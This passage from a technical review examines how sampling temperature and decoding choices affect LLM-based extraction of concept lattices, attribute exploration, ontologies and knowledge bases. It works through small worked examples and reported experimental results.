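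This doesn't explain the whole decline. An open question has many wrong answers, so a model that changes a wrong answer will often give another wrong one, and the gains will be smaller than the losses. Accuracy can also fall on a full set of questions. In the repetition trials, which used no such selection, the base version of Llama 3 8B lost 16 points between T = 0.3 and T = 1.

Fastowski and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Renze and Guven (2024), who found no significant effect of temperature on problem solving. The two results are compatible, since answers that start out correct can get worse while average accuracy on a full set stays the same. Models have changed so much that Renze and Guven's result is now mainly of historical interest, and the 2026 comparisons are better evidence about current models.

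The selected questions can still show which correct answers are fragile. Fastowski and colleagues recorded each answer's "breaking temperature", the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten replies were correct. They combined it with the model's initial certainty into a robustness score. Answers that were numbers or places tended to score well, and names of people scored worst. The researchers suggest that names are fragile because they take more tokens, each of which can go wrong. If this is right, long attribute names in a listing would be more fragile than short ones, but a one-token "yes" would avoid the problem.

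The breaking temperature doesn't apply to yes/no cells. If the greedy answer is correct, it stays the more probable of the two tokens at every temperature, so the cell could "break" only by chance in the ten draws, however unreliable a single answer became.

### Attributes in pictures

The experiment most like filling a table used images. In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave five models a fixed list of categories of private information, such as medical data and licence plates, and asked which ones appeared in each picture. The pictures correspond to objects and the categories to attributes. Because the models named the categories that applied, this was listing elicitation with a fixed set of columns.

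One study compared five models at T = 0.1 and T = 1 on identifying categories of privacy risk in pictures, taking a majority vote over three runs. Answers were scored out of 100, with penalties for both missed and false categories. At the higher temperature, Llama 3.2 11B fell from 27 to 21 and DeepSeek-VL 7B from 20 to 12. Qwen-VL's score did not change, and the other two models fluctuated without a clear pattern. Llama 3.2 did better at T = 1 when it only had to decide whether a picture posed any privacy risk, so the better temperature depended on the task even for the same model.

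Voting caused part of the drop. At T = 0.1, all three runs gave identical answers, so the vote changed nothing. At T = 1, the categories differed between runs, and the vote removed correct ones that appeared in only a minority of runs. In a table, this would leave cells blank that should have been filled.

Other factors mattered more than temperature. Adding a short caption to the prompt raised Llama 3.2's score from 27 to 37. The model recognised only 2 per cent of the pictures labelled as containing biometric data, such as faces. In a table of its answers, the biometric data column would be nearly empty because the model makes the same errors repeatedly, and a lower temperature would not fix them.

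### From questions to cells

Most of these experiments used questions with several possible answers, while a yes/no cell has only two. The more common answer in a cell always has at least half of the readable replies, so agreement could not fall to 30 per cent. The questions were also often harder than typical cells. A model is probably more certain that a trout has no feathers than it is about the outcome of a news event, so fewer cells may change. But nobody chose these questions to resemble a table of objects and attributes, so the rate for cells could be higher or lower than in these experiments.

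Accuracy also gives wrongly filled and wrongly blank cells equal weight, although one kind of error can be much more common than the other. Suppose 100 of a table's 1,000 cells should be filled, and 4 per cent of each kind of cell flips. Four cells that should be filled become blank, and 36 that should be blank become filled. The table is still 96 per cent accurate, but 36 of its 132 filled cells, or 27 per cent, are false.

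The averages also don't show which cells change. If the researcher asks each yes/no question separately, the random draws are independent, but the cells with small margins may still cluster in a few attribute columns, and most of the changes could then fall there. For example, "is large" is vague for many animals, whereas "has feathers" is clear for nearly all of them.

### Why answers can change at T = 0

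Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but repeated runs can still differ because of the server effects that Hydari and Iqbal describe. These effects arise because a computer rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each addition gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

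A model computes its scores from a very large number of such additions. When a server processes several requests together, the batch size can change the order of the additions, which makes the scores differ slightly between runs.

For a one-token answer, small shifts in the margin between runs matter only when the margin is extremely small. Under greedy decoding, a shift of 0.01 can change a cell with a margin of 0.005 from a certain "yes" to a certain "no", but it can't change the answer in a cell with a margin of 0.2. When sampling at T = 1, the same shift changes the chance of "yes" by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

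A model that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning may reach many points where two tokens are almost tied, and a different choice at any of them can change the answer. A researcher who lets the model reason before filling in each cell should therefore expect more variation at T = 0 than one who takes a single token as the answer.

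## What do a few wrong cells do to the hierarchy?

One wrong cell can add categories, remove them or do both. It can also break true rules and create false ones. The effect depends heavily on where the cell is in the table. The four-animal table is small enough to check every case.

### One wrong cell

If a sampled answer fills the cell "bat swims", the bat gets a concept to itself, as in the earlier example. The swimmers (the penguin, the bat and the trout) also become a new concept. Swimming alone didn't define a concept before, because every swimmer also laid eggs. The eight original concepts all remain, so the count rises to ten. The rule "swims implies lays eggs" fails because the bat swims but doesn't lay eggs. The other two rules still hold.

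If the model's answer instead leaves "sparrow lays eggs" blank, the count falls to seven. The general category of egg-layers disappears, because the only egg-layers left are the penguin and the trout, and both swim. The sparrow is now a counterexample to "feathers implies lays eggs". A new rule, "lays eggs implies swims", holds in the extracted table, although it is false in the reference table.

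The measured damage from this blank depends on whether the researcher compares only extents or whole concepts. If we compare only extents, one group of animals is missing and the rest are intact. But a formal concept pairs an extent with an intent, and two of the intents have also changed. The sparrow and the penguin now share only feathers, and the sparrow's own description no longer includes eggs. Comparing whole pairs therefore gives three hidden concepts and two spurious ones.

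Flipping each of the sixteen cells in turn gives these counts:

| Concepts after the flip | False fill | False blank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | sparrow swims | |
| 6 | penguin flies; trout has feathers | penguin has feathers |
| 7 | bat lays eggs | sparrow has feathers; sparrow flies; sparrow lays eggs; penguin swims; bat flies; trout lays eggs; trout swims |
| 9 | bat has feathers | penguin lays eggs |
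| 10 | bat swims; trout flies | |

Four of the seven false fills reduce the number of categories. For example, filling "sparrow swims" gives the sparrow every attribute in the table, so its concept merges with the one at the bottom of the hierarchy. One false blank, at "penguin lays eggs", increases the number. The sparrow and the penguin then share only feathers, the sparrow and the trout only eggs, and the penguin and the trout only swimming, and each of these shared attributes defines its own category.

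Albano (2017), in *Rich subcontexts*, remarks that how small changes to a table affect its lattice is not well understood. He notes that deleting one object can remove up to half of the concepts. If we delete the row that contains a flipped cell, the tables before and after the flip become identical. Each full table has at least as many concepts as this smaller one and, by Albano's bound, at most twice as many. One flip can therefore at most double or halve the number of concepts.

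False blanks can repeatedly double the number of concepts. If ten birds all have the same ten attributes, the table is completely filled and has one concept. A false blank splits that concept into two, one with all ten birds and nine attributes, and the other with nine birds and all ten attributes. Each further blank doubles the number again if it falls in a new row and a new column. After ten such blanks, the table is still 90 per cent filled but has 1,024 concepts, none of which is the original one.

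A contranominal scale is a table that is filled everywhere except on its diagonal. Koyda and Stumme (2021), in *Boolean Substructures in Formal Concept Analysis*, attribute exponential growth in concept lattices to such patterns and report that they occur in real data as well as in random tables. In an extracted hierarchy, a few false blanks could cause this kind of growth among closely related objects, because these objects share most of their attributes.

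### The chance that a category survives

*Diamond Dicing* (2010), a paper on database queries, calls formal concepts "brittle", since one omitted cell is enough to make a concept disappear. If the cells are independent, we can calculate how brittle a given concept is. Let p(g, m) be the chance that the cell for object g and attribute m comes out filled. For the pair (A, B) to be a concept of one sampled table, three conditions must hold:

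- Every object in A has every attribute in B.
- No attribute outside B belongs to all the objects in A, since it would then be part of the intent.
- No object outside A has all the attributes in B, since it would then be part of the extent.

These conditions involve separate sets of cells, so their chances multiply:

P = ∏(g∈A, m∈B) p(g, m) × ∏(m∉B) [1 − ∏(g∈A) p(g, m)] × ∏(g∉A) [1 − ∏(m∈B) p(g, m)]

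Sakurai (2021), in *On Formal Concepts of Random Formal Contexts*, derives this product for tables in which every cell has the same chance of being filled. The same argument works when the chances differ from cell to cell. The formula does not include cells outside both A and B, which is why filling "bat swims" could not harm the category of feathered egg-layers.

To bring in temperature, we replace each p(g, m) with the cell's fill chance, 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)). Suppose every filled cell in the four-animal table has a margin of 2 and every blank cell a margin of −2. The feathered egg-layers (sparrow and penguin) then have these chances:

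| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cells inside the concept are filled | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| The two birds share no other attribute | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| No other animal has feathers and lays eggs | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| The concept survives | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

At T = 1, each cell is correct 88 per cent of the time, but the concept appears in fewer than half of the sampled tables. The whole table is correct 75 per cent of the time at T = 0.5, 13 per cent at T = 1 and less than 1 per cent at T = 2.

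A concept with more cells is more fragile. With the same margins, a concept of ten objects and five attributes needs fifty filled cells, so it would survive at most 40 per cent of the time at T = 0.5 and at most 0.2 per cent at T = 1. Something close to it would usually remain, such as nine of the objects with the same five attributes, but a strict comparison would count the original as hidden and its near-copies as spurious. Real margins differ from cell to cell, and if one inside cell has a margin of 0.2, the concept's chance of surviving at T = 0.5 cannot exceed 0.60, however large the other margins are.

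Rules that cover many objects are fragile too, because one exception refutes a rule. A table might have 100 birds, with every feathers cell filled and a margin of 4 in every cell for laying eggs. If no other object has feathers, the rule "feathers implies lays eggs" holds only when all 100 egg cells are filled. The chance of this is 97 per cent at T = 0.5 and 16 per cent at T = 1, even though 98 per cent of the individual cells are right at T = 1. At T = 2, it is about three in a million.

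### Equal accuracy, different rules

The accuracy of the cells is a poor guide to the quality of the rules, although temperature experiments usually report accuracy. Yang and Lee scored both the cells and the rules in their tables of rare diseases and clinical signs. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of filled cells or predicted rules that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cells or rules that the model found).

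In one test, GPT-4o-mini rejudged all 1,296 cells for the 36 diseases and 36 signs that the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B had collected. The F1 for cells was 0.46 both before and after, but the rules differed noticeably, with their F1 rising from 0.30 to 0.40. Part of this difference may be because the original rules came from an interactive procedure rather than a completed table.

In a larger test, GPT-4o-mini filled in a fixed table of 122 diseases and 160 signs. Only 22 per cent of the cells it filled were correct, yet 91 per cent of the rules computed from that table were valid in the reference table. Yang and Lee read this as conservative output, but their figures imply about 3,400 filled cells where the reference has 1,398. The high precision may instead come from how they scored the rules. A rule counts as valid if every reference disease that has the signs in its premise also has those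 in its conclusion, so a rule is automatically valid if no reference disease has all the signs in its premise. An overfilled table could produce many such rules, with long premises that no reference disease meets, and this would make precision look high. Yang and Lee don't report how many of the rules were of this kind.

### Where the cells are not independent

The survival formula requires the cells to be drawn independently, which asking a separate yes/no question for each cell should ensure. The uncertain cells can cluster in a few columns, as long as the formula uses each cell's own chance of being filled. A single average error rate for the whole table would overstate the risk to concepts made of clear cells and understate it for concepts made of vague ones.

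The independence assumption fails in listing elicitation, where one reply fills a whole row and its errors tend to occur together. Suppose that the penguin's cells for feathers and eggs always have the same value, and likewise for the sparrow. Two draws then decide the four cells inside the concept of feathered egg-layers. In the example above, the chance that all four are filled at T = 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.78. Dependence can also lower that chance. If the model stops after five attributes, mentioning one leaves less room for another, so a category defined by both becomes less likely.

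Answers also depend on each other if the researcher asks the questions in one conversation, because the model's input then includes its earlier answers. A "yes" to "Does a bat have feathers?" may make a "yes" to "Does a bat lay eggs?" more likely. In principle, a researcher can measure this dependence by sampling the whole table many times and counting how often two cells flip together.

### When every answer is a coin flip

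When the model must answer yes or no, its table at very high temperatures is random and about half filled. The number of concepts in such a table is a useful baseline, because an unusually large or small hierarchy might be a sign of noise.

Emilion and Lévy (2005), in *Size of random Galois lattices and number of closed frequent itemsets*, give an exact formula for the average number of concepts in a random table. For m objects, n attributes and a fill chance of p, it is

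E = Σₖ C(m, k) Σₗ (−1)ˡ C(m − k, l) [1 − pᵏ(1 − pˡ)]ⁿ

where k runs from 0 to m, l runs from 0 to m − k, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of m. The inner sum is the chance that a given set of k objects is the extent of a concept. With four objects, four attributes and p = 1/2, the terms for k = 0 to 4 are 0.77, 1.63, 1.58, 0.91 and 1, which add up to about 5.9.

The four-animal table has eight concepts, and a random table of the same size has slightly fewer on average. But an extracted 4 × 4 table with six concepts could be random, or it could be correct except for one cell wrongly filled in, "trout has feathers". Counting concepts isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so recognising noise requires measures of individual concepts.

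For larger tables, the count depends strongly on how full the table is. Emilion and Lévy calculated these averages for random tables with 15 objects and 15 attributes:

| Share of cells filled | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 33 |
| 50% | 186 |
| 80% | 750 |
| 90% | 489 |
| 95% | 136 |
| 100% | 1 |

They also generated 50 random tables at each density, and the averages came out very close to the formula.

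The ends of this table show how random errors affect a uniform block of cells. A block that should be empty has 10 concepts on average when 5 per cent of its cells are false fills, while a block that should be full has 136 when 5 per cent are false blanks. The same error rate therefore produces far more spurious categories among objects that share everything than among objects that share nothing. The four-animal table barely shows this effect because it has no large filled block.

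High temperature also moves the share of filled cells towards one half. If a large table starts out sparse, this will tend to raise the number of concepts. If it starts out 80 per cent filled, the number may fall even as errors increase, so a smaller hierarchy at a higher temperature isn't evidence of fewer errors. If unreadable replies are recorded as blanks, the table instead empties as the temperature rises, until only two concepts remain, one containing every object and one containing none.

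Adding objects lets noise create more categories rather than averaging it out. Emilion and Lévy show that if the number of attributes stays at n and the number of objects grows, the average number of categories approaches 2ⁿ, the largest number possible. With ten attributes, all 1,024 combinations end up as categories. Every combination has some chance of appearing in a row, so with enough rows they all appear, and no informative rule remains. The same holds at any fixed temperature above zero, provided that the margins stay within some limit and nothing truncates the less probable answer.

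Sakurai studied how the number of concepts grows when objects and attributes both increase. In his model, each of n items becomes an object or an attribute with equal chance, and half the cells are filled on average. The mean number of concepts eventually exceeds n^(ln n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. His proof suggests that n above ten billion is enough for this bound to hold, so the result describes growth at very large n and does not predict the size of a realistic hierarchy.

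### When answers decide the next question

So far, a wrong answer has changed only one cell. In attribute exploration, another way of extracting a hierarchy, an expert (either a person or a language model) confirms or refutes proposed rules, and the answers also determine which rules the program generates next.

*Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions* (Borchmann and Ganter, 2015) describes the procedure. The program keeps a list of example objects and a list of accepted rules. It looks for a rule that fits all the examples but does not follow from the accepted rules, and asks the expert whether it holds in general. If the expert says yes, the program adds the rule to its list. If not, the expert must give a counterexample, an object that fits the premise but lacks something in the conclusion, which the program adds to the examples. The exploration ends when no such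 rule is left. It can save a great deal of work, because a few well-chosen objects may settle all the rules.

The guarantees depend on the expert. According to *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021), the basic version requires an expert who can answer every question about the subject correctly. Borchmann and Ganter require only that the answers be consistent with one another, and describe even this assumption as "probably unrealistic". A sampled language model may violate this assumption, because it can accept a rule in one reply and name an exception to that rule in the next.

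Suppose the examples so far are the sparrow, the penguin and the bat, and the next question is "Does everything that lays eggs have feathers?" The correct reply is no, with the trout as the counterexample. The program adds the trout to the examples, and the exploration goes on to find the three true rules and all eight concepts.

Now suppose the model replies "yes". The program records the false rule and doesn't check it again. A later query is whether everything that swims has feathers and lays eggs, because the penguin is the only swimmer among the program's examples. If the model replies "yes" again, the trout never enters the table, and the exploration ends with six concepts. The general category of egg-layers and the category of swimming egg-layers are both missing.

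But the model may well name the trout this time. That answer is correct but contradicts the accepted rule, because the trout lays eggs and has no feathers. If the program keeps the rule, it will reject a true example or change one of the trout's cells.

The opposite mistake is a false counterexample. Suppose the program queries the model on whether everything with feathers lays eggs, and the model wrongly gives the sparrow as a counterexample. The program drops the true rule and will not propose it again, because it proposes only rules that every example obeys. The error can go unnoticed because it need not cause a contradiction. Some of its consequences can still be corrected. If the program later proposes the false rule "lays eggs implies swims", the model can refute it with another bird, such as the robin, whereas a fixed table would have kept the rule.

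The program can also use a false rule to fill cells without asking another question. In the version that Borchmann and Ganter discuss, the expert may describe a counterexample only in part, and the program completes the description from the accepted rules. If the model has accepted "lays eggs implies feathers" and later gives the turtle as an animal that swims, lays eggs and does not fly, the program would add feathers to the turtle. A single random error could give feathers to every egg-laying reptile, fish and insect that the model described only in part, and lowering the temperature afterwards would not remove any of these false entries.

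### Contradictions in a working system

Yang and Lee's system uses a small language model as the expert. The system starts with ten or twenty clinical signs and no diseases. For each proposed rule, such as "every disease with these three signs also has this fourth one", it retrieves passages about diseases and checks up to ten candidate counterexamples. If none refutes the rule, the system accepts it.

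In *Attribute Exploration on the Web*, Jäschke and Rudolph accept a rule if a web search turns up no counterexample. This is a practical choice, since the web has many more facts about single objects than statements about what holds for all of them. They warn that the results of such searches are usually both incomplete and partly wrong. When a search misses every counterexample to a false rule, the rule is accepted.

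Temperature could affect this kind of error in two ways. If the model has to name the candidates, sampling can produce some that greedy decoding never would. If each independent try has a 10 per cent chance of naming a true counterexample, ten tries would find at least one 65 per cent of the time. But sampling also makes the model more likely to misjudge a candidate's cells, and so reject a true rule or miss an exception.

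When a later disease conflicts with a rule that the system has already accepted, Yang and Lee's program checks the relevant cells again and records the conflict, but it does not fully retract the rule. In the runs that started with twenty signs, the logs were as follows:

| | Contradictions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 57 | 6 |
| Llama3.2 3B | 132 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 105 | 8 |

The 294 contradictions led to only 14 corrections. These runs used temperature 0, so deliberate sampling did not cause the contradictions. Sampling would add errors to a process that already leaves most contradictions unresolved.

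Accepted rules also influence which signs the system adds as columns. It searches for new passages using the signs in a rule's conclusion, and takes further signs from those passages. A false rule can therefore lead it to different passages and signs. Starting from the same ten signs, the Gemma run ended with 18 diseases and 46 signs, the Llama run with 44 and 68, and the Qwen run with 36 and 36. Two runs of one model at a high temperature could also diverge in this way, though probably by less. The tables behind their hierarchies would then be hard to compare cell by cell, because many cells would exist in only one of them.

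A whole exploration is unlikely to finish without a changed reply. The Llama run that started with ten signs made 444 queries. If sampling had a 1 per cent chance of changing each reply independently, only about one run in ninety would proceed exactly as it did under greedy decoding. Many changed replies would do little harm, but a single early false "yes" could keep a whole group of objects out of the table.

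Some variants of the method require less of the expert. *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts* (2019) allows the answer "unknown", which would suit a cell whose margin is close to zero. *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts* (Felde and Stumme, 2022) allows experts to contradict one another and gives a way to explore the views they share. Several replies sampled from one model could replace the group of experts, but they would share the model's systematic mistakes, so a false rule that the model nearly always accepts would count as a shared view.

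## What happened when whole hierarchies and knowledge bases were extracted at different temperatures?

Only one experiment repeated a whole extraction at both T = 0 and T = 1. Two runs at T = 1 differed from each other about as much as two runs at T = 0. An earlier project built hierarchies using a very high temperature for one step and T = 0 for the rest, but reported no comparison with other settings.

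### Proposing at T = 2, checking at T = 0

In *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023) questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to build hierarchies of named categories joined by "is a" links. These categories are not formal concepts, because there is no table of objects and attributes.

The program starts from a seed category, such as animals, and explores each category in the hierarchy in turn:

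1. It asks whether the category has any generally accepted subcategories.
2. If so, it collects a list of them.
3. It asks for a short description of each one, which later questions include as context.
4. It checks each proposed subcategory and drops those that fail.
5. It inserts the others, asking which existing categories lie above and below them.

Only the listing step uses sampling. The program prompts the model for the list 100 times at T = 2 with top-p 0.99, stopping each reply after one token. It keeps every token that reaches a minimum count, which Funk and colleagues set between 5 and 20 depending on the subject. It then generates a full list at T = 0 starting with each of these tokens and merges the lists.

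Sampling a single token avoids much of the damage that high temperatures do to long replies. The threshold also removes stray tokens. In the earlier example with 1,000 other tokens, those tokens together made up 69 per cent of replies at T = 2, but each had only a 0.07 per cent chance, so none is likely to appear five times in 100 replies.

Temperature and threshold have to be considered together. Suppose that a list can begin with three tokens, which have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at T = 1. At T = 2, these become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10, and top-p 0.99 keeps all three. The chance that each token reaches the threshold in 100 draws is:

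| Probability at T = 1 | T = 1, threshold 5 | T = 2, threshold 5 | T = 2, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 91% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 98% | under 1% |

The rarest token is included when the temperature is raised, unless the threshold is raised too. The 60 per cent in the last column means that a token near the threshold may be included in one run and excluded in the next, which would add or remove a whole list of subcategories.

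The paper says that top-p 0.99 usually left fewer than a hundred tokens, and often fewer than ten. That is surprisingly few for T = 2, since Roush and colleagues counted tens of thousands in long texts when temperature was applied before truncation. OpenAI's software may have truncated before applying the temperature, or the first token of a list may have been very predictable. Either way, the sampling was probably less random than is usual at T = 2.

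### Goats at three thresholds

Funk and colleagues published their goat hierarchy at three thresholds. At 20, their preferred setting, it has 24 categories, including dairy goats, meat goats and show goats. Show goats have no subcategories at this setting. At 10, Nigerian Dwarf show goats and Toggenburg show goats appear. At 5, these have subcategories too, such as "Show Quality Nigerian Dwarf Goats", and the hierarchy includes "Coat color/pattern", which is not a kind of goat.

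So a lower threshold brought in real but unimportant categories, along with at least one false one. Even at a threshold of 20, the program treated "Nigerian Dwarf" and "Dwarf Nigerian" as two breeds, and it found the Miniature Nubian but never the Nubian, a well-known dairy goat. At most five tokens can each come up 20 times in 100, so there are at most five lists, and the program misses any breed that isn't in one of them.

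The best threshold seemed to depend on the subject. Funk and colleagues preferred 5 for subjects with a widely accepted classification, such as animals and plants, and 20 for looser ones, such as activities. In these comparisons, they varied the threshold but kept the temperature at 2. Like a higher temperature, a lower threshold admits less probable tokens, but it does not change their probabilities.

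### What the checks removed

Before inserting a proposed subcategory, the program prompts GPT-3.5 at T = 0 to check whether it is actually a single instance (as Yale is of a university) or a part (as toes are of feet). It also checks whether the proposal belongs under the seed and under the category that produced it. These last two checks guard against drift, as when "tree" led to "apple" and "apple" led to "iPad". If either answer is "no", the program requests a clearer name and tries again before giving up.

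| Seed | Threshold | Categories kept | Dismissed by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 20 | 545 | 227 |
| Animals | 5 | 976 | 273 |
| Buildings | 20 | 402 | 624 |
| Diseases | 5 | 982 | 497 |
| Drinks | 20 | 240 | 73 |
| Fuels | 20 | 131 | 66 |
| Goats | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Music | 20 | 453 | 89 |
| Plants | 5 | 1,385 | 435 |

Across the nine subjects, the checks dismissed 2,299 proposals, 31 per cent of the total. The share ranged from 16 per cent for music to 61 per cent for buildings. We can't attribute these dismissals to the high temperature, because the program also proposes bad subcategories at T = 0, when it writes out the full lists. We also don't know how many dismissals were correct. Funk and colleagues had no reference hierarchy to compare against, so they judged the results by looking through them and found them "quite reasonable".

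Some separate evidence suggests that sampling more freely helps with proposing. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) had models list mathematical theorems at T = 0.7 and T = 1, with and without top-p 0.9, and reported the most distinct theorems at T = 1 without truncation. Clearer instructions and longer lists per question also increased the number of distinct theorems.

### How one wrong "no" can lose several links

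The insertion step depends on reliable answers because it does not test every pair of categories. To place a new category, the program starts with the most general existing categories and works downwards. If the model's output is no when asked whether the new category belongs under an existing one, the program skips everything below that existing category. It then searches in a similar way from the bottom up for categories that belong under the new one. This procedure avoids many questions, and it accounted for 3,228 of the 8,357 direct links in the nine hierarchies.

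The shortcut is valid only if the links are transitive, meaning that if A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C, then A is a kind of C. GPT-3.5's answers were not always transitive, even at T = 0. It answered that hospitals are healthcare facilities and that healthcare facilities are commercial buildings, but also that hospitals are not commercial buildings.

Funk and colleagues imposed transitivity anyway. If the program finds hospitals while listing healthcare facilities, a subcategory of commercial buildings, it places hospitals under commercial buildings too, without querying the model. But if it first finds hospitals while listing public buildings, it queries the model about commercial buildings, gets a "no" and never checks healthcare facilities, although the model would have returned "yes". The link between hospitals and healthcare facilities then stays missing unless a later list includes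 hospitals. The hierarchy therefore depends on the order in which the program discovers categories, and sampling in the listing step can change that order.

Sampling the checks as well would make this worse. Suppose a new category belongs under four existing ones, nested inside one another, and each question has a margin of 2. At T = 1, each answer is "yes" with probability 0.88. Four separate questions would find 3.5 of the four links on average, while the search from the top would find only 2.9, because it stops at the first "no". At T = 0, both methods would find all four links, which is a good reason to keep the checks at that temperature.

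A false "yes" spreads upwards instead, so a program that wrongly puts the iPad under apples also puts it under trees and plants. Wrong cells can change a concept lattice but can't make it inconsistent, because its order comes from the inclusion of extents, which is always transitive.

### Ten runs at T = 0 and ten at T = 1

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) made the comparison that Funk and colleagues didn't, but they extracted a knowledge base instead of a hierarchy. A knowledge base is a collection of facts in the form subject, relation, object, such as "Hammurabi, instance of, king".

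Their program starts with one entity and prompts the model for every fact it can give about that entity. It then has the model identify which objects in those facts are named entities, and prompts for facts about each of them, until no new entities turn up. This applies listing elicitation repeatedly. The prompts restrict the model to one topic because runs without such a limit had cost thousands of dollars and never finished.

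Giordano and Razniewski ran the whole extraction on the topic of ancient Babylon ten times at T = 0 and ten times at T = 1, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. All twenty runs finished, each in about three hours. The first three rows give averages and standard deviations.

| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,670 ± 202 | 1,706 ± 146 |
| Classes (such as "king") | 404 ± 49 | 414 ± 39 |
| Facts | 11,671 ± 1,455 | 11,920 ± 1,190 |
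| Overlap of entities between two runs | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Entities with a close match in the other run | 58.3% | 57.2% |

The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of entities found in both runs by the number found in either. For two runs of the same size, a value of 0.33 means that half of each run's entities also appear in the other. The last row also counts entities whose names differ slightly but which a program that compares meanings judged to be nearly the same, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

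The number of classes hardly changed, but ten runs per temperature are too few to rule out a moderate effect. There were about ten more classes at T = 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 30 fewer to 50 more. The other counts varied by about a tenth from run to run, so moderate effects on them can't be ruled out either.

Giordano and Razniewski compared T = 0 runs with each other and T = 1 runs with each other, but did not report how similar a T = 0 run was to a T = 1 run. The average overlap within each group could be similar even if the higher temperature consistently replaced some entities with others.

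Changing the prompt language or the model mattered much more than changing the temperature. When the prompts were in ten different languages, the share of entities with a close match fell to 28 per cent, even after translation into English. Across different models, 50 per cent of entities had a close match, counting only the models that finished. Starting from a different entity, such as the Hanging Gardens instead of Hammurabi, made almost no difference.

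### Why the runs at T = 0 differed

The T = 0 runs differed from the first reply. Each began with a request for facts about Hammurabi, but the replies contained between 14 and 40 facts. The first two runs gave 32 and 33 facts, of which only seven were identical. The server effects described earlier could cause this in replies that long. Some of the differences are only in wording, though, because the count required exact matches.

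Differences then grew as the extraction went on, because the program queries the model only about entities that earlier replies mentioned. Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 entities that appeared in the first run but not the second. Ten were missing because the entity that had led to them was also missing. Five were present under a slightly different name. In three cases the second run lacked the particular fact that had led to the entity, and in two it included the phrase but did not treat it as a named entity.

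The extra randomness at T = 1 hardly changes the overlap, perhaps because further random choices don't make two lists much more different once they have diverged.

The results were different for short answers in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, which asked for the catalogue codes of biomedical terms. When GPT-3.5 answered the same question ten times at T = 0, it nearly always gave the same code, even for terms that are rare on the web. Across eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, the codes for rare terms varied considerably, while those for common terms stayed the same and were almost always right. The two studies used different models, so answer length may not fully explain the difference. But a yes/no cell is closer to a catalogue code than to a list of forty facts, so Giordano and Razniewski's result is weak evidence that temperature would not affect a yes/no table.

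Their result also applies only to models that finish the extraction. Of the five other models they tried, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B were still running after 96 hours. Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities by then, many of them invented, and Teuken kept adding a syllable to the name of a Babylonian king, with each version counted as a new entity. A higher temperature might break such a loop or produce more invented names, but they did not test these models at T = 1.

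### Keeping what several runs share

Two runs at T = 0 overlapped more on well-known entities. Giordano and Razniewski measured an entity's fame by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, a large public database. Entities missing from Wikidata had a close match in another run 49 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the best-known quarter. The same was true at T = 1, where well-known entities also matched more often. If this is also true of hierarchies, their categories of obscure objects will be the least repeatable at either temperature.

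They also split nine of the T = 0 runs into three groups of three and kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. This left 689, 564 and 671 entities, about 60 per cent fewer than in an average run. The share of entities with a close match in another group was 75 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for single runs.

For the version they released, they instead kept every fact that appeared in at least three of the ten T = 0 runs. The effect of this choice is clear from their counts:

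| Minimum number of runs | Facts kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53,320 |
| 2 | 20,859 |
| 3 | 12,738 |
| 5 | 6,532 |
| 10 | 1,160 |

Of the facts found, 61 per cent appeared in only one run. The full set of counts implies that two runs shared about 4,200 identical facts on average, or 36 per cent of a run. The researchers chose three because the curve stops falling steeply there, and this choice also gave a total close to that of a single run.

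Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the facts were true, so the shared ones may include consistent mistakes. They also did not combine runs at T = 1, so the experiment doesn't show which temperature would give the better combined result.

They also did not compute a concept lattice. Somebody could build one by treating the entities as objects and each relation with its object ("instance of king") as an attribute. Unless the different wordings were merged first, two such lattices would probably differ a great deal even at T = 0, because an attribute worded in two ways counts as two attributes.

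### Software designs and other extractions

*A Model Is Not Built By A Single Prompt* tested more temperatures than either study, on the software designs mentioned earlier. It ran GPT-3.5 on descriptions of ten systems, such as a hotel booking service, 50 times per system at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. The scores are F1 against a reference design, averaged over the systems.

| | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Best temperature |
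|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Attributes | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| "Is a" links | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.8 |
| Other links | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

No score moved by more than about 0.04 over the whole temperature range. Changing the prompts had a larger effect. Using a separate prompt for "is a" links, instead of one prompt for all the links, raised their F1 from about 0.10 to about 0.32.

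The differences are so small that the best temperatures may not carry over to other systems. Some individual systems did better below 0.5 and others above it. The paper suggests that finding classes takes more creativity than finding links. If so, we would expect the best temperature to be higher for classes, but it was lower.

The link scores also don't show how errors in the class list would affect the links, because in this experiment the model received the correct class names before it looked for links. In a real extraction it would receive its own list, and if a parent class were missing, all its links would be missing too. Finally, average F1, like average accuracy, can stay steady even when the 50 runs differ widely.

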